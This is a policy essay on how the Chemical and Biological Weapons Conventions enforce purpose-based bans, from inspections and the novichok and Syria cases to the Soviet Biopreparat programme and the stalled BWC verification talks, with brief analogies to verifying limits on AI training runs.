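Julian Perry Robinson, who wrote with Meselson about the risks of exempting disabling chemicals, observed that OPCW staff see mainly listed chemicals. This is consistent with the inspection rules. At sites that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, inspections aim in particular to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The Verification Annex allows sampling only "to check for the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals". An inspector at a pesticide factory is therefore looking for known weapons, and the samples aren't meant to detect a new poison that is on no Schedule.

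Inspectors apply something like the types-and-quantities test at the smaller Schedule 1 facilities, where they check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". At Schedule 2 sites they also check that nobody has diverted the chemicals to a banned activity, and can consult the plant's records to do so.

Everywhere else, enforcement falls to governments. *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003) describes their duties. Article VI requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures" to ensure that people on its territory make, keep and use toxic chemicals, listed or not, only for permitted purposes. Article VII requires each party to make the convention's prohibitions part of its criminal law, apply that law to its citizens abroad, and help other parties with legal cases.

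Sims, a specialist in international relations at the London School of Economics, argues that a national law must include the general purpose criterion to meet these duties. If the law forbids only the chemicals on the Schedules, police have no chemical weapons offence to charge when someone prepares an attack with a different chemical. He also wants such laws to bind ministers, soldiers and government scientists. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does this in a section that campaigners persuaded the government to add.

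National law can also punish concealment. Under the British act, a company commits an offence if it fails to file a declaration without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives false information. A prosecutor who finds that a company lied about its output does not have to prove what the chemicals were for.

Many governments were slow to pass such laws. Early in 2003, nearly six years after the convention took effect, only 42 parties, or 28%, had laws covering all the key areas. The other 108 had no law or one with gaps, or the OPCW did not know what laws they had. Of 86 governments that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 said they had no legislation to enforce any of the basic prohibitions in Article I. Only 57 were enforcing the rule that a buyer of Schedule 3 chemicals in a country outside the convention must supply a certificate stating what the chemicals will be used for.

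By 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties (67%) had laws covering all of what the OPCW calls "initial measures". Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had passed no law or had not reported one (OPCW, 2025). This is a large improvement since 2003, although the categories may not match exactly. Progress has nearly stopped, however, and the number of parties with complete laws rose by only two in the last year of the count. According to a statement the OPCW published in December 2025, the initial measures are not enough, and governments also need controls on exports, chemical security and research with both peaceful and military uses.

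These figures measure laws on paper, not whether anybody checks small plants. A government that wants chemical weapons is also unlikely to investigate itself, and the convention provides for challenge inspections in that case.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection can cover "any facility or location" in another party's territory or under its control, according to the definition on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Splitting production among small plants therefore gives no legal protection against such an inspection, although other governments will find it harder to know where to send the inspectors.

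The procedure is in Article IX and Part X of the Verification Annex. The requesting government names the country and the provision it suspects the country of breaking, and gives the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, because the inspected government only has to receive it 12 hours before they arrive in the country. Nobody from either country may be on the inspection team, but the requesting government can send an observer.

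The inspected government has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Such an inspection is much harder to block than one that needs a majority vote to begin. If the request proves abusive, the council can consider making the requesting government pay.

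During an inspection, the inspected government can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons under rules called managed access. It may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers or limit the team to a sample of rooms that the team chooses. It must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is innocent. The government can also keep the inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which may be long enough to move a small stock. To make that harder, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site while they wait.

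No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. There are several likely reasons. A request may expose the spies or satellites that supplied the information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the stock is gone, the accused government can present the result as proof of innocence. It can also respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Governments with suspicions have also had gentler options, such as asking privately for an explanation.

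The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but that is nearly impossible to measure. The record shows that a strong legal power to inspect unreported sites can go unused for decades if only governments can request an inspection and each request strains diplomatic relations.

### Bond v. United States

Diplomats wrote the convention's definition of a chemical weapon to cover any that an army might invent, and they set no minimum quantity. When a country puts that definition into its criminal law, the same words apply to private quarrels, a problem the US Supreme Court faced in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

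Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband was the father of her best friend's unborn child. She took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, online. Over several months she spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the chemicals and avoided them, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon.

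The prosecutors had a good case on the wording of the law. The American statute follows Article II closely, both chemicals were toxic, and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Neither chemical is on a Schedule, but the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals.

All nine justices nevertheless decided for Bond. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, said the statute did not reach her crime. The US Constitution leaves most ordinary crime to the states, and he held that Congress would have had to say clearly that it meant to change this. He also relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon". He pointed out that, on the prosecutors' reading, parents who thought of poisoning their children's goldfish with a little vinegar would be guilty of possessing one. The other three justices thought the statute plainly covered Bond, but that Congress had no power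 to pass a law reaching a case like hers.

The case is good evidence that a purpose-based ban with no lower limit can cover far more than its drafters had in mind. It is weaker evidence that courts elsewhere would narrow such a ban, because the majority relied heavily on the division of power between the US federal government and the states. The ruling did not change the convention, and the majority accepted that federal prosecutors could still use the statute against terrorism and assassination.

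Roberts read the statute more narrowly but gave no quantity, list of chemicals or degree of harm that would separate a chemical weapon from a poisoning too small for the statute to cover. Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the three justices who disagreed with Roberts's reasoning, objected that people could no longer tell from the text of the law what it forbade.

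## Cases outside the lists: nerve agents, chlorine and incapacitating chemicals

Several of the best-known chemical attacks since the convention took effect used a substance that was not on any Schedule at the time. In most of them, the general purpose criterion made the legal question easy, because nobody could argue that poisoning a former spy or dropping chlorine on a town was a permitted purpose. Governments instead disputed who was responsible. The main exception is law enforcement, where governments disagreed about the purpose itself.

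### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Two police officers were also exposed. That June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury. Sturgess sprayed her wrists with it, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later.

The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, Western governments knew about novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty. They feared exposing their sources and publicizing a new class of nerve agent to anyone who wanted one. Russia has always denied researching or producing novichoks, and denies carrying out the attack.

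The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes the Salisbury poison as "a toxic chemical that is unscheduled". Under the general purpose criterion, it was still a chemical weapon as soon as someone held it in order to kill people. If the convention had banned only the chemicals on its Schedules, the poison would have been legal to make and keep.

Britain identified the chemical, then asked the OPCW to check. According to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, an OPCW team collected its own samples from the victims and the surroundings, and several independent laboratories confirmed the British result. The OPCW reported what the chemical was but did not call it a novichok or say who had used it.

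Britain itself accused Russia, telling the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its own materials. Russia replied that Britain should use the convention's procedure for asking another party to clarify a doubt, but Britain did not. The measures that followed did not require the convention. British authorities charged Russian intelligence officers with the attack, and Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

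### Rival proposals for Schedule 1

The parties responded by adding chemicals to Schedule 1, which they had never changed before. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed additions in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own at the end of November.

The joint proposal described two families of novichoks, each by a general formula with four variable parts. Kelle calculates that such a formula covers about 3 × 10^11 possible structures, and that this count leaves out some kinds of variation. With those included, the number has no theoretical limit. Russia's proposal had five parts. The first two covered the same families as the joint proposal but included only seven chemicals. Another part listed chemicals of a different type that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War.

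Listing a broad family of chemicals makes it harder for a chemist to evade the list by slightly altering a molecule. But the family may also include many substances that are not very toxic, which was Russia's objection.

The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the Council voted down Russia's package, mainly because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote. Russia dropped the disputed part, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

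Using the poison was already illegal, so listing it only changed how closely the OPCW could monitor it. Governments now had to declare facilities that made the new Schedule 1 chemicals, admit inspectors, and report each year's planned work in advance. Novichoks also counted towards the one-tonne national limit.

Adding the nerve agent used in Salisbury to the Convention's schedules also brought it into inspectors' routine sampling, which covers only scheduled chemicals. The OPCW has since added data on some of the newly scheduled chemicals to the database its laboratories use to identify samples.

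The new duties are not retroactive, so a government does not have to declare a novichok facility that it dismantled before the change took effect. Former Soviet scientists say that novichoks came from an institute at Shikhany. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia announced the institute's demolition in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation.

### The next nerve agent was not on the list either

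In August 2020, about two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Germany, where he was treated, asked the OPCW to analyse samples from him. The analysis found another nerve agent that was not on Schedule 1, even though the schedule had hundreds of billions of possible entries. The agent was the first novichok known to have been used since the amendment, and its structure combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just added.

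The general purpose criterion covered the new chemical without amendment, but investigators still did not get into Russia. Russia first proposed an OPCW visit, which never took place even though the organisation had a team ready. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other parties used the formal clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that did not answer the questions, and accused four European governments of abusing the convention. Fifty-five parties repeated the request that November. None of them asked for a challenge inspection, and Kelle doubts that one would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who was responsible.

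Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He still considers the Schedules useful for verification, but points out that they are harder to apply than they look. The officials who do much of the day-to-day oversight usually cannot tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, though a chemist can.

Kelle also recommended that the parties use their 2023 review conference to reaffirm that the general purpose criterion is not limited to weapons for wars between states. The convention's text contains no such limit, but the negotiators were thinking mainly of armies, and Kelle worries that repeated assassinations with toxic chemicals could weaken the ban. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

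### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014. Destroying them could not solve the problem of chlorine, which is on no Schedule and which every country needs to treat water.

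In 2014, while Syria's declared stockpile was leaving the country, an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that attackers were repeatedly using chlorine as a weapon in villages in the north. The mission had no authority to identify them. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN later blamed government forces for several of the attacks, but it ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

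The parties then voted in June 2018 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. Its investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017, Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April 2018. They identified 43 people killed by the gas at Douma. Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected these findings.

In July 2020 the Executive Council went further and applied the ban to chlorine that Syria might still have. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) quotes the decision, which gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, including any chlorine "that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". Syria had to declare even a small amount of chlorine held for attacks, but could keep as much as its waterworks needed without declaring it.

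This is a clear example of the OPCW applying the general purpose criterion to possession of an unlisted chemical. It came six years after the first findings of chlorine attacks, and it relied on Syria to admit what the chlorine was for. Syria completed none of the required measures, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights in the OPCW, including its vote.

### What inspectors found after Assad

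The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave the OPCW access it had never had. Syria had declared 26 sites connected to chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's report of May 2026, there may have been more than 100 others. Inspectors had visited over 20 places since March 2025 and thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army was investigating.

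In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites. Nineteen of the 26 problems the OPCW had identified in Syria's declaration since 2014 were still unresolved.

Progress has been faster since then. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to Eyon (2026) in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. The original 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the outstanding measures first, but in November 2025 the Conference let the Council take account of partial progress.

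The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference of the States Parties in The Hague (23 to 27 November 2026) that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria announced the same week that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, as Shatta (2026) reported in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* for the Syrian state news agency.

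The work of finding and destroying chemical weapons could still stall. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warns that the United States has halted its funding for it.

The bombs had been illegal since Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whatever they contained. Inspectors had spent more than a decade asking the previous government about gaps in its declaration. They found the bombs because a new government let them look.

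### The Moscow theatre siege and the law-enforcement exemption

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian security forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the gas. Russia's health minister said the gas was based on a derivative of fentanyl, a medical anaesthetic, but the government never published its exact composition. The Convention's Schedules did not list chemicals of this kind.

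Russia had a much better argument here than anyone could make for Salisbury or Douma. The convention permits law enforcement, and freeing hostages from armed criminals on a country's own territory is law enforcement in the ordinary sense. Critics who wanted to call the gas a chemical weapon had to argue, under the types-and-quantities test, that a chemical that kills so many of the hostages it is used to free does not suit that purpose. The guidelines that Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed in 1994 would have ruled out the gas by allowing police to use only riot control agents, but the parties had never adopted them.

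No government made a formal complaint under the convention. Many sympathised with Russia over the siege, and some may have wanted to keep the option of using similar chemicals themselves.

The parties took 19 years to settle part of the question. In December 2021 the Conference voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. In the majority's view, a government that stocked such aerosols for its police could no longer rely on the law enforcement exemption. The decision does not cover other ways of delivering these chemicals, such as injections.

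Drafters of other purpose-based bans can learn from how the parties narrowed a permitted purpose without amending the treaty or adding a chemical to a list. The new interpretation applies even to anaesthetics that nobody has invented yet. But the governments that voted against the majority's interpretation can deny that it binds them, and they were the ones most likely to need persuading.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

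Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals. In about 3,000 of them, soldiers needed medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

Most of the evidence made public concerns CS, a common tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, mentions Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. If the findings are correct, the purpose is plainly military. Russia denies using illegal munitions, rather than claiming a permitted purpose, and accuses Ukraine of using them.

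In the best-documented incident, a drone dropped a gas grenade into a Ukrainian trench in September 2024. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that samples from the trench contained CS. In November 2026 Ukraine sent the other parties a report of its own investigation, which Meduza describes as the first to link the gas to the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

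The OPCW has confirmed the chemical, but Ukraine has attributed its use to Russian troops through its own investigation. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, while Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication.

During the November 2026 Conference, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, and said the next steps should include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW. Russia has asked the OPCW to send experts to investigate alleged Ukrainian use of toxic substances. On 25 November, Russia and the OPCW were still discussing a visit, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026).

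The United States also accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking gas used in the First World War. Russia denied the accusation. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so the case allows a rare comparison between a listed chemical and an unlisted one in the same war. So far, the listing has made no visible difference to how the parties have dealt with the accusation.

Accusations have also been made outside Ukraine and Syria. In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. In October 2025 the OPCW's then director-general called the growing number of allegations around the world "of great concern" in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

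### Action before and after use

In each of these cases, the parties acted jointly, if at all, only after someone had used the chemical, and often years later. The Salisbury attack prompted the 2019 additions to Schedule 1, though these were partly preventive because they included chemicals that, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, the United States had studied but never developed into weapons.

| Case | First use | Main collective response | Delay |
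|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic aerosol, Moscow | October 2002 | Decision on law enforcement, December 2021 | 19 years |
| Chlorine, Syria | 2014 | Demand that Syria declare it, July 2020 | 6 years |
| Novichok, Salisbury | March 2018 | Additions to Schedule 1, November 2019 | 20 months |
| Novichok, Navalny | August 2020 | Only questions and joint statements by groups of parties | None taken |
| CS, Ukraine | 2022 | Only joint statements by groups of parties | None taken |

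All these cases became public because somebody used a chemical, so they are a biased sample. If the rule persuaded a government not to start a programme, or if a private warning ended one, there may be no record of it. Governments have also destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that they declared under the convention, but these were mostly known agents such as mustard gas, sarin and VX, which a ban based on lists would also have covered.

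Still, there is no known case in which governments used the general purpose criterion to stop another government's unlisted weapon before its first use. The legal definition was broad enough every time, but they lacked early evidence and access to the country.

The same weakness would be more serious in a treaty on AI training. After a chemical attack, inspectors can test the victims' blood or the soil around them, but when a developer splits a forbidden training run among four data centres, nobody is hurt and there is nothing to sample. The first public sign might be the finished model, and by then the treaty would have failed to prevent anyone from building it.

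Police have been more successful than diplomats at stopping the misuse of chemicals outside the Schedules. In *Bond*, the US Supreme Court listed earlier prosecutions under the American chemical weapons statute. One defendant had enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people. Another had tried to obtain VX and chlorine for an attack on a federal courthouse. Potassium cyanide and chlorine are on no Schedule, and in both cases the authorities stepped in before anyone was poisoned. They could use informants, search a home without the owner's consent and arrest a suspect. The OPCW has no such powers over a government.

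## The Biological Weapons Convention: a purpose-based ban without lists or inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and no lists like the ones OPCW inspectors start from. It has only a promise not to hold biological weapons and some procedures for complaining about a party that breaks it. The convention's record over half a century is the closest thing there is to a test of a purpose clause on its own.

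### Article I and the chemical rule

The first paragraph of Article I commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Those purposes include prophylactic (disease-preventing) work, such as making vaccines, and protective work, such as making masks and detectors. The second paragraph forbids weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for any other hostile purpose.

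Unlike the chemical rule, the biological rule on agents does not mention intent, so the ban on agents depends entirely on the types-and-quantities test. This wording directs attention to what a government holds and whether it can justify holding it. Read very literally, the rule would let a laboratory keep a small culture suitable for vaccine research while planning to grow a weapon from it. That reading would defeat the point of the treaty, and vaccine research that nobody intends to do is a poor justification for keeping the culture.

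Quantity is also a weaker clue to purpose in biology. Fifty tonnes of nerve agent is too much to be for testing gas masks, but germs multiply, so a government can keep one vial, as any hospital laboratory might, and grow more when it wants a weapon.

The biological treaty also defines permitted purposes more loosely, allowing any peaceful purpose. It has no separate exception for law enforcement, so a dispute like the one over the Moscow theatre gas is harder to start.

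| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a substance | Intent, plus types and quantities | Types and quantities |
| Permitted purposes | Four groups | Anything prophylactic, protective or otherwise peaceful |
| Lists of substances | Three Schedules | None |
| Declaration thresholds | Set by Schedule | None |
| Reports | Compulsory declarations | Annual returns that the treaty does not require |
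| Inspections | Routine and challenge | None |
| If a party suspects another | Clarification, Executive Council, challenge inspection | Consultation, then a complaint to the UN Security Council |

Parties agreed at review conferences to exchange the annual returns, called confidence-building measures, which cover such things as high-security laboratories and defence research. By December 2025, 117 governments had sent one for that year, a record for the sixth year running, according to CBW Events (2025), a series of reports on the convention's meetings. More than a third of the parties had not sent one, and nobody checks the returns for accuracy.

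### New science without new lists

The parties review the convention about every five years and use these meetings to agree on what Article I covers. The Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the interpretation they agreed on at the previous conference, in 2006. Under that interpretation, Article I covers agents that are "naturally or artificially created or altered", and their components, whether they harm people, animals or plants. It applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields. The parties also agreed that using a biological weapon violates Article I, although the article never mentions use, and that releasing harmful germs in open-air experiments without a peaceful justification is inconsistent with it.

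This part of the design has worked well. In August 2026 Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on strengthening the treaty, pointed to recent reports of AI systems designing viruses never seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Article I already covers any such virus that a government makes for hostile use. Nobody has to spend months describing its structure first, the way the chemical treaty's parties did for novichoks.

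But the parties interpret the treaty by consensus, so a few governments can block additions to the agreed interpretations. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that a committee went through the convention article by article for almost two weeks and could not agree on a text, so the earlier interpretations still stand.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that took charge of its official texts. In 1973, after signing the convention but before it took effect, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation to develop biological weapons.

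Biopreparat was officially a civilian body that ran pharmaceutical and biotechnology institutes, some of which did make vaccines and medicines. The defence ministry secretly set and funded much of the research. Many junior scientists did not know what their work was for, and others believed it was defensive. Biopreparat worked alongside older military laboratories and institutes belonging to other ministries. Estimates of the total workforce go as high as 60,000 people at dozens of sites, but they rely heavily on defectors' memories.

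The programme also kept factories on standby. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, stood inside a complex with a civilian cover. Ken Alibek, who had run it, said that it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent once the government ordered wartime production. In peacetime it did not need to hold anything like that amount. An outsider who applied the types-and-quantities test to the stock might have found little to object to, and Article I has no equivalent of the chemical treaty's rules on what a plant is capable of making. (The work at Stepnogorsk was still illegal, because Article I forbids developing such weapons as well as stockpiling them.)

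The first public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later analysed the tear-gas shells, at first found the story plausible. In 1992 he was able to take a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

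By then defectors had revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an organisation far larger than Western intelligence agencies had imagined. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes. The hosts denied any offensive work. Alibek, who had become Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths and ordered the offensive programme to stop.

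Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to open sites to one another, but the visits never included Russia's military laboratories and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russian officials have since again denied that the programme broke the treaty. The United States says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia also denies.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, violated it on an enormous scale for about 17 years. The problem was that other governments lacked information, and the convention gave them no right to inspect. The wording was not at fault, since nobody has seriously argued that Article I permitted what Biopreparat did.

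### Three American projects

In the Soviet case, the key facts were hidden. When the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects in September 2001, the facts were fairly clear, and the argument was about the projects' purpose.

- **Clear Vision** was a CIA project to build and test copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The agency feared that such bomblets might be for sale, and wanted to know how well they worked. The tests used no live disease agent.
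- **Jefferson** was a plan by the Defense Intelligence Agency to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, in order to find out whether the American vaccine protected against it.
- **Bacchus** was a Pentagon test of whether someone could build a small germ production plant from commercial goods without being noticed.

The US government said that all three were defensive and therefore legal. That argument is strong for Jefferson, because the planned quantity was tiny and testing a vaccine is clearly a prophylactic purpose. Clear Vision is harder to defend. The exception for protective purposes appears in the paragraph on agents but not in the paragraph on weapons, which forbids any device "designed" for hostile use. A working copy of a bomblet arguably has the same design as the original, whatever the copier's intent. The government replied that its own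 purpose in building the copies was to understand a threat. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether this was enough.

Article I does not settle which side was right, and no institution existed to decide. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual returns, so other governments had no chance to ask about them beforehand. Critics argued that the United States would have called the same work a weapons programme if it had found Iran doing it in secret.

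Bacchus matters most for detection. The team bought ordinary equipment on the open market, assembled a working plant in the Nevada desert and made a harmless organism in it, apparently without arousing suspicion. Every purchase had an innocent explanation, so someone checking purchases one at a time would have had nothing to report. This was a single trial by a well-funded government team, and a real weapons maker would run more risk of discovery by handling dangerous germs and recruiting people willing to do so. Still, it is decent evidence that a small plant can escape notice if nobody has a reason to look for it. A developer who splits a training run into pieces that each look ordinary might escape notice in the same way, although large numbers of AI chips are harder to pass off as a routine purchase.

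### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia accused it and the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. Nobody disputed that the laboratories existed or that the Pentagon had helped to pay for them. The money came from a programme that began by cleaning up the remains of the Soviet weapons effort, and both governments said that it now helped Ukraine to store germs safely and track diseases. Russia produced documents that it said proved the laboratories were working on weapons, and cited other evidence, including an American patent for releasing insects from a drone. None of this showed that anyone had made a weapon, and a senior UN disarmament official told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

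Russia used both of the convention's procedures. Under Article V, a party can call a consultative meeting of all the parties. The only such meeting before Russia's was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island and the parties reached no firm conclusion. Russia's meeting took place in Geneva in August and September 2022. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's questions at length. Most of the governments that spoke thought the answers were sufficient, but Russia did not. The meeting worked by consensus, so its report could only record that the parties disagreed.

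Russia then became the first party to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members investigate. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

The accusation was very weak and the result was reasonable, but a well-founded complaint could have ended the same way. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The interpretation that the Seventh BWC Review Conference reprinted also requires a complaint to include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", so the accuser must supply proof before anyone has been allowed to collect it. The UN Secretary-General can investigate without a Council vote, but only when someone reports that a biological weapon has been used, not while a government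 is still building one.

The lack of inspectors also hurts governments that are falsely accused. Ukraine could explain its laboratories, but there was no inspectorate it could invite to verify its account.

### The protocol and the present talks

After the revelations about the Soviet Union, the parties tried to add a verification system to the convention. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol started in 1995. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each government to send declarations to a new organisation. The organisation, the deadline and even the word "verification" were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not yet agreed on.

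By 2001 the group's chairman had produced a compromise text that provided for declarations of the most relevant sites, visits to them, and investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said that redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, and that visits would expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. The group needed consensus, so the rejection ended the talks. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

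The American refusal was decisive, but there were other objections. Non-aligned governments had rejected how the compromise text was put together, according to a CBW Events report on the 2022 review conference. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, blames the failure on disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. He adds that the technology made these disputes harder to settle, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector checking its use may see company secrets.

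The first American argument was partly right, because visits to declared sites would not have found a plant like the one in Bacchus. But they might have caused real trouble for Biopreparat. Its main institutes were large and known, and their thousands of staff would all have had to keep to the same story. The *New York Times* published its disclosures six weeks after the rejection, which led some critics to suspect that Washington had wanted to keep visitors away from projects like Bacchus.

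Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider it along with six other subjects, including scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, when, according to CBW Events, delegates were on page 21 of a 29-page draft. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure slightly overstates the group's progress, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States had questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding and had resisted agreement on some other points.

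Even complete success in the negotiations would not create an inspectorate, because the draft would only set up another working group to discuss verification. On 21 August, more than fifty years after the treaty took effect, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on the group's topics, according to a United Nations transcript. The topics follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, then agents and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery.

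The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The next review conference was to follow in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### A norm without enforcement

Many people who work on the convention think it has done much better than its machinery suggests. Many commentators had feared that biological weapons would become widespread. CBW Events calls it an "underlying success" that they did not, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the December session with a video message saying that the treaty had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological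 weapons* (2026). In the same message he complained that it provides no way to verify compliance.

No government today admits to having biological weapons or says that it would be entitled to use them. In the 1960s, by contrast, the United States openly kept them. It is unclear how much of this change is due to the treaty. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. Biological weapons are also hard for an army to use, since they act slowly and can infect its own troops, and governments with nuclear weapons have less need of them, so some would probably have given them up without the treaty.

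The norm has also shaped how governments cheat. The Soviet Union had to disguise its programme as a pharmaceutical industry, which cost money and created thousands of potential witnesses. Apartheid South Africa, also a party to the convention, hid a much smaller programme behind front companies, and the details came out in public hearings after the government changed. Forcing offenders to hide has some effect, but it evidently did not stop a government that was prepared to pay for concealment.

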